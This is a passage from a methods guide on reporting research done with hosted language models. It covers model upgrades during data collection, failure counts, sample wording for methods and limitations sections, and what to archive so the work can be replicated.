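| 2 | 13 Mar to 2 Apr | gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | Full-size | swedencentral | Standard | Default temperature; reasoning effort "none"; 500-token limit | 100 / 300 | 1.6 s / 1.9 s | 2 / 21 |

A move to another region would start a third row, even with the same snapshot. A fallback to a mini model would also start a new row, although its dates would overlap with the main model's. If a model also scored the answers, the scorer needs its own table, because its deployment may have changed on a different day.

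The answer counts show that condition and deployment are partly confounded. If the paper also reports the share of "yes" answers in each cell, readers can redo the main comparison without the raw data.

A paper should report failures separately for each condition, counting every request that never produced a usable answer because of an error, a filter, a timeout or an empty response. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of disaster reports written by models, 25% of calls under one method and 8% under the other were cut short in a trial run on one event. A single figure for the trial run would have hidden this difference. Raising the token limit from 32,000 to 48,000 reduced the overall share of calls cut short to 1%.

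Failure counts also let readers work out how much the missing answers could have changed a result. In segment 2, 56% of B's answers and 50% of A's were "yes", a difference of 6 points. If all 21 missing B answers had been "no" and both missing A answers "yes", the difference would have been about 1 point. If those answers had been reversed, it would have been about 10 points.

### Sample wording

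The team in this example could write the following in its methods section:

> We collected 800 answers between 16 February and 2 April 2026 through one Azure deployment (type Standard) in Sweden Central. The deployment ran gpt-4o-2024-08-06 until 12 March, when Microsoft upgraded it to gpt-5.1-2025-11-13. We dated the upgrade from the model name returned with each answer. The prompts and token limit stayed the same, and GPT-5.1 ran at its default reasoning effort ("none"). Because we started condition B late, GPT-4o gave 300 of the 400 answers in condition A but 100 of the 400 in condition B. We therefore compared the conditions within each model, a decision we made after the upgrade. Condition B raised the share of "yes" answers by 12 percentage points on GPT-4o (95% interval 1 to 23) and by 6 points on GPT-5.1 (−5 to 17). The combined estimate is 9 points (1 to 17).

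The limitation should say what the switch prevents the team from concluding:

> We cannot tell whether condition B has the same effect on both models. The effect on GPT-5.1 could be anywhere from 22 points smaller than on GPT-4o to 10 points larger. We have only 100 answers from GPT-4o in condition B and can't collect more on this deployment type, because Microsoft has retired the snapshot there. After the upgrade, condition B lost a larger share of its answers to failed requests (21 of 321) than condition A (2 of 102). Our results may not apply to later GPT models.

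If the paper had said only "We used GPT-4o", that would be false for half of the answers. Adding the snapshot name would make the statement look more careful, but it would still be false for those answers. A reader would also take the 17.5-point difference in the pooled data as the effect on GPT-4o, when the team's own estimate for that model is 12 points.

A team that suspects a silent update needs more cautious wording because it has no announcement to cite. It could write, "Our anchor prompts showed no change, but they had only an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 10 points." Readers can then judge how much the result should reassure them, which they couldn't do from "we found no evidence of drift" alone.

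Authors who don't know which snapshot of a public chatbot they tested can follow *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which ties its findings to a defined testing period and warns readers not to treat them as permanent rankings of the underlying models.

### What to archive

A replication package can preserve what a model produced even after the model has gone. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* observes that economists who use APIs mostly do so to acquire or code data, and that researchers can curate these outputs like other data. The following files cover most studies:

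| What to archive | What it lets other researchers do later |
|---|---|
| Every raw response, including errors and blocked answers | Score the answers again and recount the failures |
| The full text of each prompt, with its settings | Put the same questions to another model |
| Anchor answers with their dates | Check the date of a switch or look for one the team missed |
| Request logs | Sort the answers into segments |
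| Human-coded samples | Test a replacement scorer |
| Code, with the version of every software package | Rerun the analysis |

Raw responses are the most valuable of these, because final scores alone don't show the decisions that produced them. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) reanalysed stored answers from models that had extracted information from companies' financial disclosures. With the same answers, counting more sections and labels raised the measured rate of current or past shocks from 34% to 89% in one setup. Changing the counting rules also reversed the sign of a regression coefficient in all four setups, though the change was statistically detectable in only two. According to the paper, a failed extraction is missing data and shouldn't count as evidence that the information was absent from the disclosure.

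Because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, they could still be compared with the correct answers after half of the main models were no longer available. About one in five of the items that models' outputs presented as copied from a prompt matched nothing marked in it. But Sarkar started saving raw outputs only partway through the project, so one of the main models was missing from part of the reanalysis.

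The same project shows that an archive can't replace access to the models. An earlier version of the study had reported that models from two companies were inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the study's own software had caused the failures by giving up on requests after 60 seconds. By then the host had withdrawn the models, so Sarkar couldn't repeat the failed requests and withdrew the claim.

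A team that can't publish the text of its requests and outputs, because of copyright or because participants discussed private matters, can publish hashes instead. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* gives the time, the model name, a hash of the request and a hash of the output for each of 264 outputs. Because a hash changes whenever the text does, anyone later allowed to see the originals can confirm that they match the ones in the study. Nobody can recover or rescore an answer from its hash, so the team should still keep the full text in secure storage if its ethics approval allows this.

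The package also has to work. The first test in *Reproducibility in an AI World* is that the code runs from beginning to end without an error. For a study of a hosted model, it helps to put the requests in one script and the analysis in another that reads the saved responses, so that the analysis still runs after the model has been retired, and without a paid account. A colleague should try the package on a different computer before publication, since missing files and unlisted software versions were the most common faults that Angermeir and colleagues found. They also found a package whose online repository had expired, so the files should go in an archive that promises permanent storage.

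With all this, another team can check every calculation from the saved answers onwards. It can't add a condition or test a different prompt on the retired model, because that would require new answers. Sending the archived prompts to a newer model is still worthwhile, but it tests what Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call robustness, meaning whether similar findings appear when the data stay the same and the model changes. If the newer model gives a different result, the original finding may still have been correct for the model that produced it.
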